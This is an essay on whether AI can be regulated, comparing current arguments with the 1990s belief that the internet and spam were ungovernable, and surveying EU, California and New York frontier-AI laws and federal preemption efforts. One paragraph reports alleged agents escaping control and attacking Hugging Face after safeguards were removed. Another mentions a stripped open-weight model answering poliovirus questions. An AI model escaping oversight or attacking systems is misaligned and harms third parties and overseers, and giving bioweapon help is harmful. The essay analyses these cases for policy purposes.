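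State attorneys general, internet providers and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, could sue spammers, but individual recipients could not. According to Coyne, Congress gave the FTC no extra money or staff for the work.

MX Logic, a company that sold email filtering, found that 97 percent of the spam passing through its system in 2004 broke the new CAN-SPAM Act. UPI's *Feds flop at stopping spam* (2005) quoted a Boston lawyer who called the Act "largely ineffective" and said that spam had increased. A week later, the Federal Trade Commission's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) was more favourable. It counted more than 50 lawsuits under the Act, 20 of them brought by the Commission. The Commission's staff had also tested 100 leading online retailers and found that 89 percent stopped sending email when asked.

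These findings are compatible because they describe different senders. The retailers had names, addresses and reputations to protect, and most of them obeyed the Act. Most spam came from people who had taken care to be hard to find, and nearly all of them ignored it. The Act therefore regulated the retailers rather well, but it did not control the senders who had always been the main problem.

### How filters kept email usable

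Email survived mainly because providers learned to keep spam away from readers. By 2005, some told the FTC, they were refusing more than 80 percent of incoming traffic at the point of connection because it came from machines known for sending spam. Software then scored the remaining messages by their content and routing information and put suspicious ones in a junk folder. When FTC staff posted new email addresses on public websites to attract spam, one free email service blocked 86 percent of it and another 95 percent.

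Providers also acted on outgoing mail. Spammers had taken over large numbers of home computers without their owners' knowledge, and by most estimates these machines sent well over half of all spam. Some sent mail directly to the recipient's provider, bypassing the checks at the owner's provider. Many providers blocked this direct route and limited how many messages a customer could send. One reported that spam sent this way from its network had fallen almost to zero.

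None of this made sending spam unprofitable. A bulk mailer had told an FTC forum that he could make money with fewer than one reply per million messages. If a filter blocks 95 percent of a mailing, the sender can reach as many inboxes as before by sending 20 times as many messages, which costs very little. Filters can therefore protect readers while spammers keep sending. Coyne reports that spammers still send an estimated 160 billion messages a day, nearly half of all email.

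A filter that stops nine in ten ordinary advertising messages is good enough, because the aim is to keep email usable. It has to stop a larger share of fraudulent messages, since one convincing message can empty a bank account. The FTC noticed that spam was shifting toward fraud. In a phishing attack, a message poses as a bank or other business to obtain personal details. An industry group counted 176 distinct phishing attacks in January 2004 and 14,135 in July 2005.

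### What technology prevented and what Congress chose

Email's design made enforcement difficult under any law. The basic protocol requires only the recipient's address to be correct, so a sender can forge everything else. In a 2004 report on whether to pay informants, the Federal Trade Commission drew on more than 60 cases and identified the main hurdles as finding the spammer, proving responsibility and collecting the money. The commission could not compel a foreign company to reveal who had registered a website. By early 2005, Microsoft had won $620 million in judgments against spammers and collected $500,000, less than a tenth of one percent, according to a trade report that Smith cited.

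The FTC also declined to set up a do-not-email list like the one for telephone sales calls. Its chairman, Timothy Muris, had already said that he would advise consumers not to bother signing up. Spammers could have used the list to check which addresses were real, and the agency would have had little chance of identifying them. This was a sound technical objection, because the telephone list depended on callers the agency could trace.

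The spam law's other weaknesses were Congress's choice. Congress could have required consent before the first marketing email, as California did, let recipients sue, or paid for more investigators. It had already banned unsolicited fax advertising in 1991, and a federal appeals court upheld that ban.

A consent rule on its own would probably have changed little. If 97 percent of spam already broke the weaker law, a stricter one would have outlawed only the remaining 3 percent. The European Union did adopt a consent rule, which took effect in October 2003, but the European Commission's *Fighting spam, spyware and malicious software* (2006) reported that spam still made up 50 to 80 percent of the messages sent to users, most of it from outside the EU.

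Money for enforcement seems to have mattered more. The Commission reported that the Netherlands cut Dutch spam by 85 percent with five full-time staff and €570,000 of equipment. The Dutch regulator OPTA, in *First year's fight against spam yields positive results*, also cited independent findings that much less spam was coming from the Netherlands. Both bodies were praising their own policies, and the cut did not affect spam sent to Dutch inboxes from abroad. In Finland, where the authorities imposed filtering, spam fell from 80 percent of email to about 30 percent.

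An American version of the Dutch team might have had more domestic spam to pursue. In April 2005 the security company Sophos named the United States as the largest source of spam, with 35.7 percent of the total. Such figures are rough, because hijacked computers disguise where a message began, and the FTC thought no reliable statistics existed. Still, Congress could probably have achieved a real reduction in spam from American senders by paying for enforcement, though no statute it passed could have removed most of the world's spam. Because Congress also overrode the state laws, nobody could find out how well California's would have worked.

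### Did the belief help to make itself true?

If legislators think a technology is ungovernable, they may pass a weak law, and its failure will seem to prove them right. Charles Mann made a related argument in a 2001 essay that *Technology Review* later excerpted as *The Myth of a Free Internet* (2014). He called the internet's supposed ungovernability "more of a hope than a fact" and warned that people who insisted on it were staying out of the process that would set the rules, leaving large corporations to settle them among themselves in private. Coyne applies a version of this argument to spam and sees a parallel in current attempts to override state AI laws.

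Some evidence supports Coyne. Ron Wyden, one of the Act's main sponsors, told the Senate that "e-mail is not a medium that respects, or even recognizes, state borders". Senator John McCain said in 2003 that he would vote for a spam law and take credit for it, "but will it make much difference? I don't think so." A legislator who expects so little from a law has little reason to fight for a larger budget.

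But Wyden was arguing for a national law to replace many state ones, which would make little sense if he thought law could not work. Three dozen state legislatures had evidently thought they could regulate spam. Coyne also cites President Clinton's view that the internet "should be a free-trade zone", but that is a claim about what governments ought to do. The marketing industry's interests are a simpler explanation for the Act's weakness. The Direct Marketing Association had warned that heavy regulation might "strangle electronic commerce at birth". It opposed a ban for years, began to support legislation in October 2002 when fraudulent spam threatened its own members' email, and welcomed a single law that spared them California's. The belief that email crosses borders freely gave the industry a respectable argument, but it would have wanted the state laws overridden anyway.

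Mann's prediction about private rules was closer to what happened. Email providers now decide which messages reach their customers, and CAN-SPAM expressly left them free to refuse mail under their own policies. His explanation fits less well, because opponents of spam did take part in the democratic process. Eight groups, including the Coalition Against Unsolicited Commercial Email, wrote to members of Congress to argue for a consent rule, but they lost. Providers came to make the rules largely because their filters worked and lawsuits were mostly ineffective.

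The belief that the internet was ungovernable probably did some harm, mainly by lowering expectations and giving interested companies a good excuse. But the record on spam doesn't show that this belief was the main cause of the weak law. McCain and Muris had good grounds for doubting that legislation would be enough, and Congress agreed in the Act itself, which called for better technology and cooperation with other countries.

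### From 1996 to the laws now in force

States took a long time to build the controls that now exist:

- **1996:** Barlow and Johnson and Post publish their forecasts. Congress restricts indecent material online.
- **1997:** The US Supreme Court strikes down part of that restriction.
- **2000:** A French court orders Yahoo to keep users in France away from its Nazi auctions.
- **2003:** The European Union's consent rule for marketing email takes effect.
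- **2004:** The CAN-SPAM Act takes effect and overrides most state spam laws.
- **2005:** The US Supreme Court rules that companies which promote copyright infringement are liable for it.
- **2018:** The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which governs how organisations handle personal data, begins to apply.
- **2024:** The EU's Digital Services Act, which gives platforms duties over illegal content, applies in full.
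- **2025:** Australia begins to keep under-16s off certain social media platforms.

The first court order against a major web company came four years after the forecasts, but broad duties for platforms took more than twenty years. For much of that time, legislators preferred to leave online companies alone. The American law of 1996 that provoked Barlow also protected those companies from most liability for what their users posted, and the EU adopted a narrower protection in 2000. Little of the delay was due to companies being out of reach, since CompuServe gave in to Bavarian prosecutors in 1995.

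## Today's arguments that AI cannot be regulated

Few people who doubt that states can regulate AI go as far as Barlow did in 1996. The most careful recent version of the case for doubt is *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026), a working paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution. Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, distinguishes regulating how people use AI within a country, for example in hiring, lending, medicine or policing, from regulating the development of ever more capable models. He says regulating use is feasible and already under way, but on development he thinks "no jurisdiction can unilaterally constrain what capabilities exist".

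His concession covers most of what states eventually achieved online, which was mainly to regulate conduct that affected people in their own territory. The remaining forecast is narrower than Barlow's and rests on three premises: that inspectors would have nothing distinctive to look for, that states would abandon any agreement that required large sacrifices, and that AI's benefits are too widespread for restraint to last.

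### Nothing to inspect

Koonin begins with nuclear weapons, which states have contained fairly well for eighty years. A weapons programme needs enrichment plants and reactors that satellites can see, and uranium or plutonium that somebody has to mine and process. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all evaded inspectors for a time, but the inspectors had physical sites to visit. Biological weapons are harder to detect, because a small laboratory may be enough to make them. Even so, companies that make DNA to order can check the orders for dangerous sequences, and a government that vaccinated its people before an attack would leave traces.

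He puts AI at the far end of this scale. A data centre that trains language models differs only in degree from one that serves advertisements. Someone could train a model with 70 billion parameters on rented machines, and the work would look like weather forecasting to an outsider. The methods are in published papers, and the finished model is a file that people can copy in seconds. He writes that for a determined developer "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice", and that the work can be done in a bedroom.

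A bedroom is a poor example for a paper about frontier AI, because nobody could train a leading model in one. People can run or adapt an existing model at home, and in that case the premise looks right. But the credit card and the cloud account come from companies that keep customer records, and states learned to use intermediaries like these to regulate the internet. Whether outsiders could detect a large training run depends mostly on what they can learn about chips and data centres.

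This premise is a claim that states *cannot* do something. It is about physical facts, so evidence could show it to be wrong.

### States that could but would not

Koonin's other two premises are about what governments will choose. He compares limits on AI with the climate agreements made at Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris, which countries signed before withdrawing, revising their targets, or reporting compliance while emissions rose. He expects limits on AI to fare worse because AI brings military power as well as wealth, so a country that kept to a limit while its rivals ignored it would put itself at a strategic disadvantage. He thinks democracies would mostly comply in full view, while secretive authoritarian states could in practice choose whether to comply.

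Koonin argues that AI's benefits would create domestic opposition to limits. Most countries lost little by giving up nuclear weapons, whose main use is mass destruction. Limits on AI would mean forgoing better cancer diagnosis, higher crop yields and faster drug development, so oncologists and farmers would oppose them along with the technology companies. Koonin concludes that restraint is "probably unsustainable". He doesn't think public hostility to AI changes this, because most of it concerns issues such as energy use, hiring and policing, and few critics object to the United States leading in development.

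Both premises may well be true, but neither shows that AI is ungovernable. As Kerr argued about the internet, a state's unwillingness to accept the burdens of control does not show that control is impossible. The precedents are also less discouraging than they appear. By Koonin's own account, nuclear agreements slowed the spread of weapons without preventing it, and the chemical weapons treaty is "imperfect and partially violated, but not nothing". Whether slowing is enough depends on the compliance threshold. A treaty that delayed dangerous models by ten years would succeed if it was meant to gain time for defences, but fail if it was meant to ensure that nobody ever built one. Koonin holds a general treaty on AI development to a standard close to the second, but accepts partial compliance for the narrower agreements he favours.

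Those agreements would cover AI-assisted design of biological and chemical weapons, attacks on nuclear command systems, and lethal weapons that act without meaningful human control. At home, he would make frontier developers keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and share them confidentially with a government body. He would not require approval before a model's release. He also wants the government to strengthen infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, keep the United States at the frontier, and fund interpretability research, meaning attempts to work out what a neural network has learned. Verification would be easier if inspectors could read a model that way.

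One of his objections to stricter supervision also applies to his own proposal. Bank examiners have power over banks because a bank needs a charter and deposit insurance, whereas an AI developer that disliked its supervisor "could relocate, distribute, or open-source". A developer that disliked keeping records for the government could do the same. Presumably he thinks record-keeping is too small a burden to make a developer leave, which is reasonable. But then the threat of departure limits how much a state can demand, and the state has to find that limit by trying.

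### Rules for use instead of rules for models

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, drew the same distinction to argue that states *should not* regulate development. He wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with an interest in light rules for start-ups. Because fraud is illegal whether or not it involves AI, he wanted states to enforce existing laws and train prosecutors to handle cases involving AI. He argued that rules on how companies build models would burden start-ups that can't afford dozens of lawyers and would do little to protect consumers.

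Perault also appealed to the history of the internet. He wrote that American law regulated browsers and websites but not the technical protocols underneath them, including SMTP, the protocol for email. That is a fair description, but email is an awkward example. SMTP allows forged senders, so leaving it alone made spam harder to regulate. A protocol is also a published standard that no single company runs, which makes it a reasonable comparison for an open-weight model but a weak one for a hosted model, which its provider can change or withdraw.

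Rules on use may not be lighter than rules on models. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* argues that they are often far broader in scope. A rule about frontier models affects a handful of developers, while a rule about AI in hiring affects every employer that uses it. Another option is to regulate the developer as a company, much as states regulate banks and insurers. Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed this in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), arguing that rules aimed at models or uses may miss the most distinctive risks of frontier development.

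Some of those risks arise before anyone outside the company has used the model. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, blames the attack on how the company tested its models, alleging that it removed safeguards and missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI later admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times. No court has ruled on these allegations. The state is suing under general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It is enforcing existing law, as Perault recommended, but against a developer for how it developed its models.

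Another objection is that regulators cannot tell whether a model is safe. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that current American and European rules wrongly assume that benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, can do for AI what crash tests do for cars. If they are right, a certificate of safety would mean little, but a state could still require a developer to report incidents or protect its model's weights. Jang, in *We can't regulate AI*, made the related objection that politicians don't understand the technology. But the US Congress did not need to understand steam engines to require in 1887 that railway fares be "reasonable and just".

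### Weights that nobody can recall

The argument from open-weight models is closest to the slogans of the 1990s. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world in minutes and that a ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers". Others add that testing such a model before release is pointless, because users can remove its safeguards, sometimes within minutes. On this view, rules for models give only the appearance of safety, because the companies that follow them were never the danger and everyone else has the weights.

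MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open-weight models but would ban those that fail a safety assessment. To the objection that such a ban could not be enforced, he replies that people say the same of gun laws, yet many countries restrict guns with good results. Most users download weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. A banned model would still exist, but ordinary businesses would avoid it. He thinks the real gap is companies and data centres abroad, and hopes that cooperation with China could narrow it.

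This is Goldsmith's argument about friction, and it is convincing for ordinary businesses but much less so for an example that MacCarthy himself gives. Andrew Yoon, of the nonprofit CivAI, used a Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards had been removed. He told it that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and it answered. Even if a ban deterred 95 percent of users, the rest might be the people it was meant to stop.

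A provider can correct a hosted model after a mistake, but nobody can recall published weights, so a state also has more reason to require checks on open-weight models before release. Peng's argument counts against trying to ban a model that people have already downloaded, but not against rules on whether and when a developer may publish one. Such rules would bind only developers within reach of a state willing to enforce them, and would work only if nobody stole the weights first.

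### Rules that help a rival

American officials mostly cite foreign competition. When the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against Colorado's AI law in 2026, a senior department official said that "America's success in the AI race" depended on removing barriers to innovation. Koonin calls regulation that slows only Western developers "strategic abdication".

Rules might help a rival if developers move to a country with weaker rules, or if they stay and fall behind foreign competitors. Moving helps a company less than it seems to. The law firm Cooley notes that the EU's AI Act covers anyone who puts an AI system on the European market, so a developer that left Europe would still have to obey it to sell there. Falling behind is the more serious worry, but it depends on how much a rule slows a developer. Reporting accidents within 15 days takes very little time, while a two-year pause in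 training would be a long delay.

Kathryn Mueller, who wrote the second half of *We can't regulate AI*, rejected the idea of a race. She argued that societies can refuse a technology, and that most people would happily live in a country that was losing the race to build surveillance tools. This is a good reply about surveillance, but it doesn't help a government that fears a rival's AI-assisted army, because refusing the technology would not protect that government.

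The conclusion that a state should not regulate AI therefore depends largely on the prediction that its rivals will not regulate it either.

### The laws already in force

Anyone who claims that AI cannot be regulated at all has to explain several laws, some of which apply to development.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of the most advanced models since August 2025. They must tell the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce the serious risks it creates. Most of these companies have signed a code of practice on how to meet these duties, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent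 of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU's rules for developers arrived on time, but it has postponed many of its rules for use, which are supposedly the easier kind. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other European safety laws already cover. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) attributes the delay partly to trouble in producing technical standards. The same amendments added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

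California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage serious risks, protect unreleased weights and govern their own use of their models. The National Law Review reports that developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a new coding model, which OpenAI denied.

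New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until 1 January 2027, though Koonin lists it as if it were already in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. Developers will have to file disclosures, publish documents on risk and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A new state office will be able to write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

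The final RAISE Act is weaker than the original version. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that legislators cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, so a company now risks at most $1 million the first time it breaks the law and $3 million each time after that. They also stopped defining a large developer by compute and adopted California's threshold of more than $500 million in annual revenue. This answers much of Perault's worry about start-ups, since the heaviest duties now fall on companies that can afford lawyers. But a first fine cannot exceed 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue.

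These laws refute the claim that no state can regulate AI, and the weaker claim that none can regulate its development. They don't refute Koonin's argument, because none of them limits how capable a model may become. SB 53 resembles the record-keeping he recommends. Companies have so far accepted duties that cost them little, and we don't yet know how they would respond to expensive ones.

### The attempt to override state laws

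President Trump has been trying to remove state AI laws since December 2025. An executive order that month told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge those laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The attorney general's memo creating the group, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), quotes the president's complaint that 50 sets of rules make "compliance more challenging".

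In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a Colorado law on the use of AI in decisions such as lending and hiring, and the Justice Department joined the case. The law firm Proskauer thought the department's move was the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order. Colorado replaced the law with a milder one in May, before any court ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to do this.

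Congress does have that power but has not used it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would instead set national rules on audits, transparency and incident reporting, and stop states from adding obligations for developers in those areas. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep any law that protects people more than the federal one would. CAN-SPAM, by contrast, replaced California's strict spam law with a weaker national one.

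As of 29 November, no federal statute overrode the state laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) suggests that a national standard may follow, though the differences between states will remain. For now, the federal government has no binding rules for frontier developers. A June 2026 order set up a voluntary scheme in which companies share models with federal evaluators, but the scheme apparently excludes open-weight models.

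This campaign is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI laws are futile. xAI had little reason to sue over a law it could ignore, and a company that complains about the cost of complying with 50 sets of rules evidently expects to comply. The administration objects to states making these laws.

### The old premises and the new ones

Most of the current premises have a counterpart in the forecasts of the 1990s, though some of the matches are loose.

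| Premise about AI | 1990s counterpart | What has changed | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors have nothing distinctive to look for | Governments can't inspect all the traffic | A leading model needs a large data centre, which a web page never did | Cannot; testable |
| Nobody can recall published weights | The network routes around censorship | A downloaded model works offline indefinitely | Cannot; testable |
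| Users can remove safeguards | Users can disguise their location or encrypt their messages | One skilled person can publish an altered model for everyone | Cannot; testable |
| Developers can move abroad | Online acts have no location, and a site can move its server | Developers need far more equipment, staff and money than a website | Cannot; testable |
| States abandon costly limits | A country that controls the network loses trade | Governments also fear military defeat | Will not; partly testable |
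| The benefits are too broad for restraint to last | Countries must accept the open network to share in its wealth | AI's uses extend further into medicine, science and defence | Will not; partly testable |
| States should regulate use and leave models alone | States should defer to rules that users make | Today's critics accept state law for users | Should not; a judgement that rests partly on facts |

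Free copying, weak borders and evasion appear in the debates about both the internet and AI. The old problem of control is much harder with a downloaded model because the user keeps it. A person reading a banned web page needs a working host and a connection on every visit, and a state can interfere with either. Someone who has downloaded a small model needs only a laptop to run it. The closest precedents are songs and encryption programs, which people could also keep and copy.

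Military rivalry was largely absent from the earlier argument about the internet. Johnson and Post warned that a country that shut out the internet would lose trade, but China showed that a large country could keep the trade and much of its control. A government that believes AI will decide wars may refuse limits it would accept if only trade were at stake. That would explain why the government didn't regulate AI, but it wouldn't show that it couldn't.

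There is early evidence on the factual premises. In November 2026 California's attorney general still described the state as home to many of the leading AI companies, so SB 53 had not driven them out in its first year, though the law requires too little of them to be a hard test. The past year's events better support Koonin's view that restraint is politically fragile. Colorado weakened its law, New York cut its penalties by 90 percent, and the EU postponed many of its duties. But all three kept a law in place, and the EU added new bans at the same time.

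## What one failed forecast can show about another

Several arguments against regulating AI resemble arguments that people once made about the internet. The failure of the internet forecast could support two different arguments that the AI forecast will fail too. The inductive argument is that forecasts of this kind usually fail, so this one probably will too, and it needs a record of many forecasts. The argument from a shared premise is that the AI forecast relies on a step in reasoning that the history of the internet has already shown to be invalid. One good counterexample can be enough for this second argument, but it has no force against people who don't rely on the faulty step.

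### How forecasters use past cases

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, recounts that each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He realised that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. He also thought his own team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

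The members took what Kahneman called the inside view, basing their estimates on the details of their own project. The expert later took the outside view, which sets those details aside and looks at a reference class, the set of past cases used to forecast a new one. Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this approach in 1979, and Kahneman and Dan Lovallo presented it to business readers in 2003. Flyvbjerg turned it into a procedure for planning transport projects. The forecaster picks a class broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, finds the distribution of its outcomes, and then decides where the new case belongs in that distribution.

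Flyvbjerg used 172 finished road projects, 80 percent of which had gone over budget by no more than 32 percent. A planner who estimates that a motorway will cost £100 million and accepts a one-in-five chance of overspending should therefore budget £132 million. Flyvbjerg would allow a smaller margin only if the planner had evidence of estimating costs significantly better than those who planned the earlier roads.

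The internet is a single case, so it can't show how outcomes are distributed across cases. Suppose somebody has no idea how often forecasts of ungovernability fail and treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After one failure in one case, Laplace's rule of succession puts the estimated failure rate at (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67 percent, but the 90 percent range for the true rate still runs from about 22 to 97 percent. Even Kahneman's expert could draw on several teams, and Kahneman admitted in an extract published by McKinsey Quarterly that this informal survey fell short of scientific standards.

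The calculation also counts the internet forecast as a complete failure, although spam and file sharing partly confirmed it. It also assumes that AI and the internet belong in the same class, which is what the two sides disagree about.

### Which class AI belongs to

AI models are software, which suggests that they will be hard to contain. But making them also takes scarce industrial equipment, a few large companies sell them as a service, and governments expect them to matter in war. Each description puts AI in a different class and suggests a different forecast. A glossary entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, notes that there are usually several different outside views, or forecasts based on similar cases, of the same question.

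Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons has one chance of reaching 80 as a smoker and another as a runner. Philosophers usually see the problem as a difficulty for frequentists, who define a probability as how often something happens within a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that versions of the other main theories of probability face it as well, including some that treat a probability as a person's degree of belief. He thought that part of the problem disappears once we accept that probabilities are always relative to something. A technology has one chance of proving governable given that it is software and another given that it needs scarce chips, and neither is the one true probability. But Hájek conceded that this doesn't settle which probability to act on.

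More data would not settle the matter either. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, a later paper, argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes a great many predictions at once. But it accepts that those tools cannot solve the problem for an individual case, and whether states can govern AI is an individual case.

Choosing a reference class is also a problem for people who forecast construction costs, though a milder one. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that choosing the class "involves both art and science" and that obtaining valid data is the hardest part of the work. Still, a planner of an ordinary railway can easily find other railways to compare it with. Flyvbjerg concedes that the choice is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view may miss outcomes unlike anything in the historical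 record.

Knowing the details of a case can sometimes produce a better forecast than relying on similar cases alone. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) analysed forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. So an AI expert who rejects a comparison with the internet may be right, but their expertise alone is not a sufficient reason to believe them.

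### What the internet can refute

A single case cannot show how often something happens, but it can disprove a general rule. If someone argues that a restriction is futile whenever determined people can get around it, one evadable restriction that worked is enough to show that the reasoning is invalid. Kerr gave the example of services that estimate where a website's visitors are. Determined users could defeat them fairly easily, but at their best the services identified a visitor's country with 99 percent accuracy, and Major League Baseball relied on them to stream games without breaking its agreements with local television stations.

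The claim that a ban on open-weight models would stop only legitimate companies and researchers makes the same mistake of treating a rule that some people evade as one that achieves nothing. Koonin's point that training a model looks like any other computing has a similar weakness, since states governed much of the internet without reading its traffic. A state may therefore be able to control an activity it can't inspect directly, but it won't necessarily find anything as useful as a bank to act on when it tries to control AI training.

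A defender of the AI forecast can also repair the argument about evasion by adding the premise that some rules for AI work only if almost everyone complies. The repaired argument is valid, but we can't learn from the history of baseball broadcasts whether the new premise is true. Koonin's expectation that states would abandon costly limits doesn't depend on either piece of faulty reasoning, so the failure of the 1990s forecast makes it neither stronger nor weaker.

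The internet case therefore supports the argument from a shared premise, but only against people who use that premise. It gives very little support to the inductive argument. It can't show that states will manage to govern AI, because people can argue badly for a true conclusion.

### How much the claim itself tells a listener

Many people have heard the claim that AI cannot be regulated, but not any reasons for it. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, can help them work out how strongly the claim alone counts as evidence.

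Imagine 200 technologies, of which 100 prove governable and 100 do not. People say "it cannot be regulated" about 80 of the governable ones and 90 of the others. These numbers are invented. Before hearing the claim about a particular technology, a listener should think the odds that it is governable are even, or 1 to 1. The rule multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two rates:

1 × 0.80/0.90 ≈ 0.89

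Odds of 0.89 to 1 are a probability of 0.89/1.89, or 47 percent. Counting gives the same answer, since people made the claim about 170 technologies and 80 of those were governable. The listener has moved only slightly, from 50 percent to 47 percent.

The claim that a technology cannot be governed is weak evidence because people make it about nearly every technology. If they made it about only 10 percent of governable technologies and 90 percent of ungovernable ones, hearing it would lower the probability that a technology is governable from 50 percent to 10 percent.

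The failed forecast about the internet is a reason to think that people often say a technology cannot be regulated when it can. That makes the claim weaker evidence that AI cannot be regulated, but it doesn't make it evidence that AI can be. Hearing it would raise the probability that AI is governable only if people said it more often about governable technologies than about ungovernable ones. If the two rates were swapped, that probability would rise to 53 percent. Nobody appears to have measured the real rates.

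An uninformative claim can still be true. If a listener already had other reasons to put the chance of governing AI at 20 percent, hearing the claim would lower that estimate to 18 percent, and it would still be low because of those other reasons. The calculation covers only the bare assertion that AI cannot be regulated. Someone who explains that nobody can take back a published file has given a reason, which listeners have to judge by what they know about files.

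### Kennedy's fear of 25 nuclear states

Nuclear weapons provide a longer record of forecasts than the internet does. At a news conference on 21 March 1963, President Kennedy took a question about the years of failure to agree on a nuclear test ban (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). He then said he could see a world in the 1970s in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had the weapons.

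The predicted spread of nuclear weapons did not happen. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa also built nuclear weapons but later dismantled them. Dozens of other countries could have built them, according to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND. The think tank CNAS (2026) judges that efforts to prevent the spread have been relatively successful.

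Kennedy's warning was a different kind of forecast from Barlow's. *Following are some highlights from President Kennedy's news conference this evening*, a summary of the event, shows that he was describing what might happen without a test-ban agreement. Governments concluded a limited test ban later that year and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. Kennedy was arguing that states should act, whereas Barlow, like Johnson and Post, argued that action would fail. If governments act and the predicted harm doesn't follow, that is evidence against a forecast that action is futile, but not against a warning about inaction, which may even have helped prevent the harm.

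Other forecasters besides Kennedy overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed forecasts made by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the beginning of the Cold War and found them persistently inaccurate, mostly because they were too pessimistic. This record is closer to what an inductive argument needs. However, the forecasts were all about one technology, and many of the forecasters were looking at the same few governments, so a hundred of these forecasts are much weaker evidence than forecasts about a hundred technologies would be.

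Some forecasts about nuclear weapons made the opposite mistake and overestimated governments' control. After the United States built the first ones, some American policymakers believed the country could keep its monopoly indefinitely. A 1946 law gave a federal commission ownership of all fissionable material and related technical information, and restricted exchanges with other countries. The Soviet Union tested a weapon in 1949. American officials also expected too much from export controls on encryption. A critic who collected only forecasts like these could argue that governments usually overestimate their control, and would have about as much evidence as someone who collected only 1990s slogans about an ungovernable internet.

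### RAND's four technologies

Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in the same ways, and because the four technologies differ from one another. The table draws on his account.

| Technology | High barriers to developing it? | Physical assets a state can control? | What happened |
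|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Ten states built weapons, and one gave them up |
| Internet | Yes, but falling over time | Yes | Private bodies led the making of standards, and governments gained some control through physical equipment |
| Encryption products | No | No | Export rules probably limited the spread, but motivated users got strong encryption anyway |
| Genetic engineering | No | Yes | Scientists observed a voluntary pause on some experiments in the 1970s, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist broke the rules and announced the birth of gene-edited babies |

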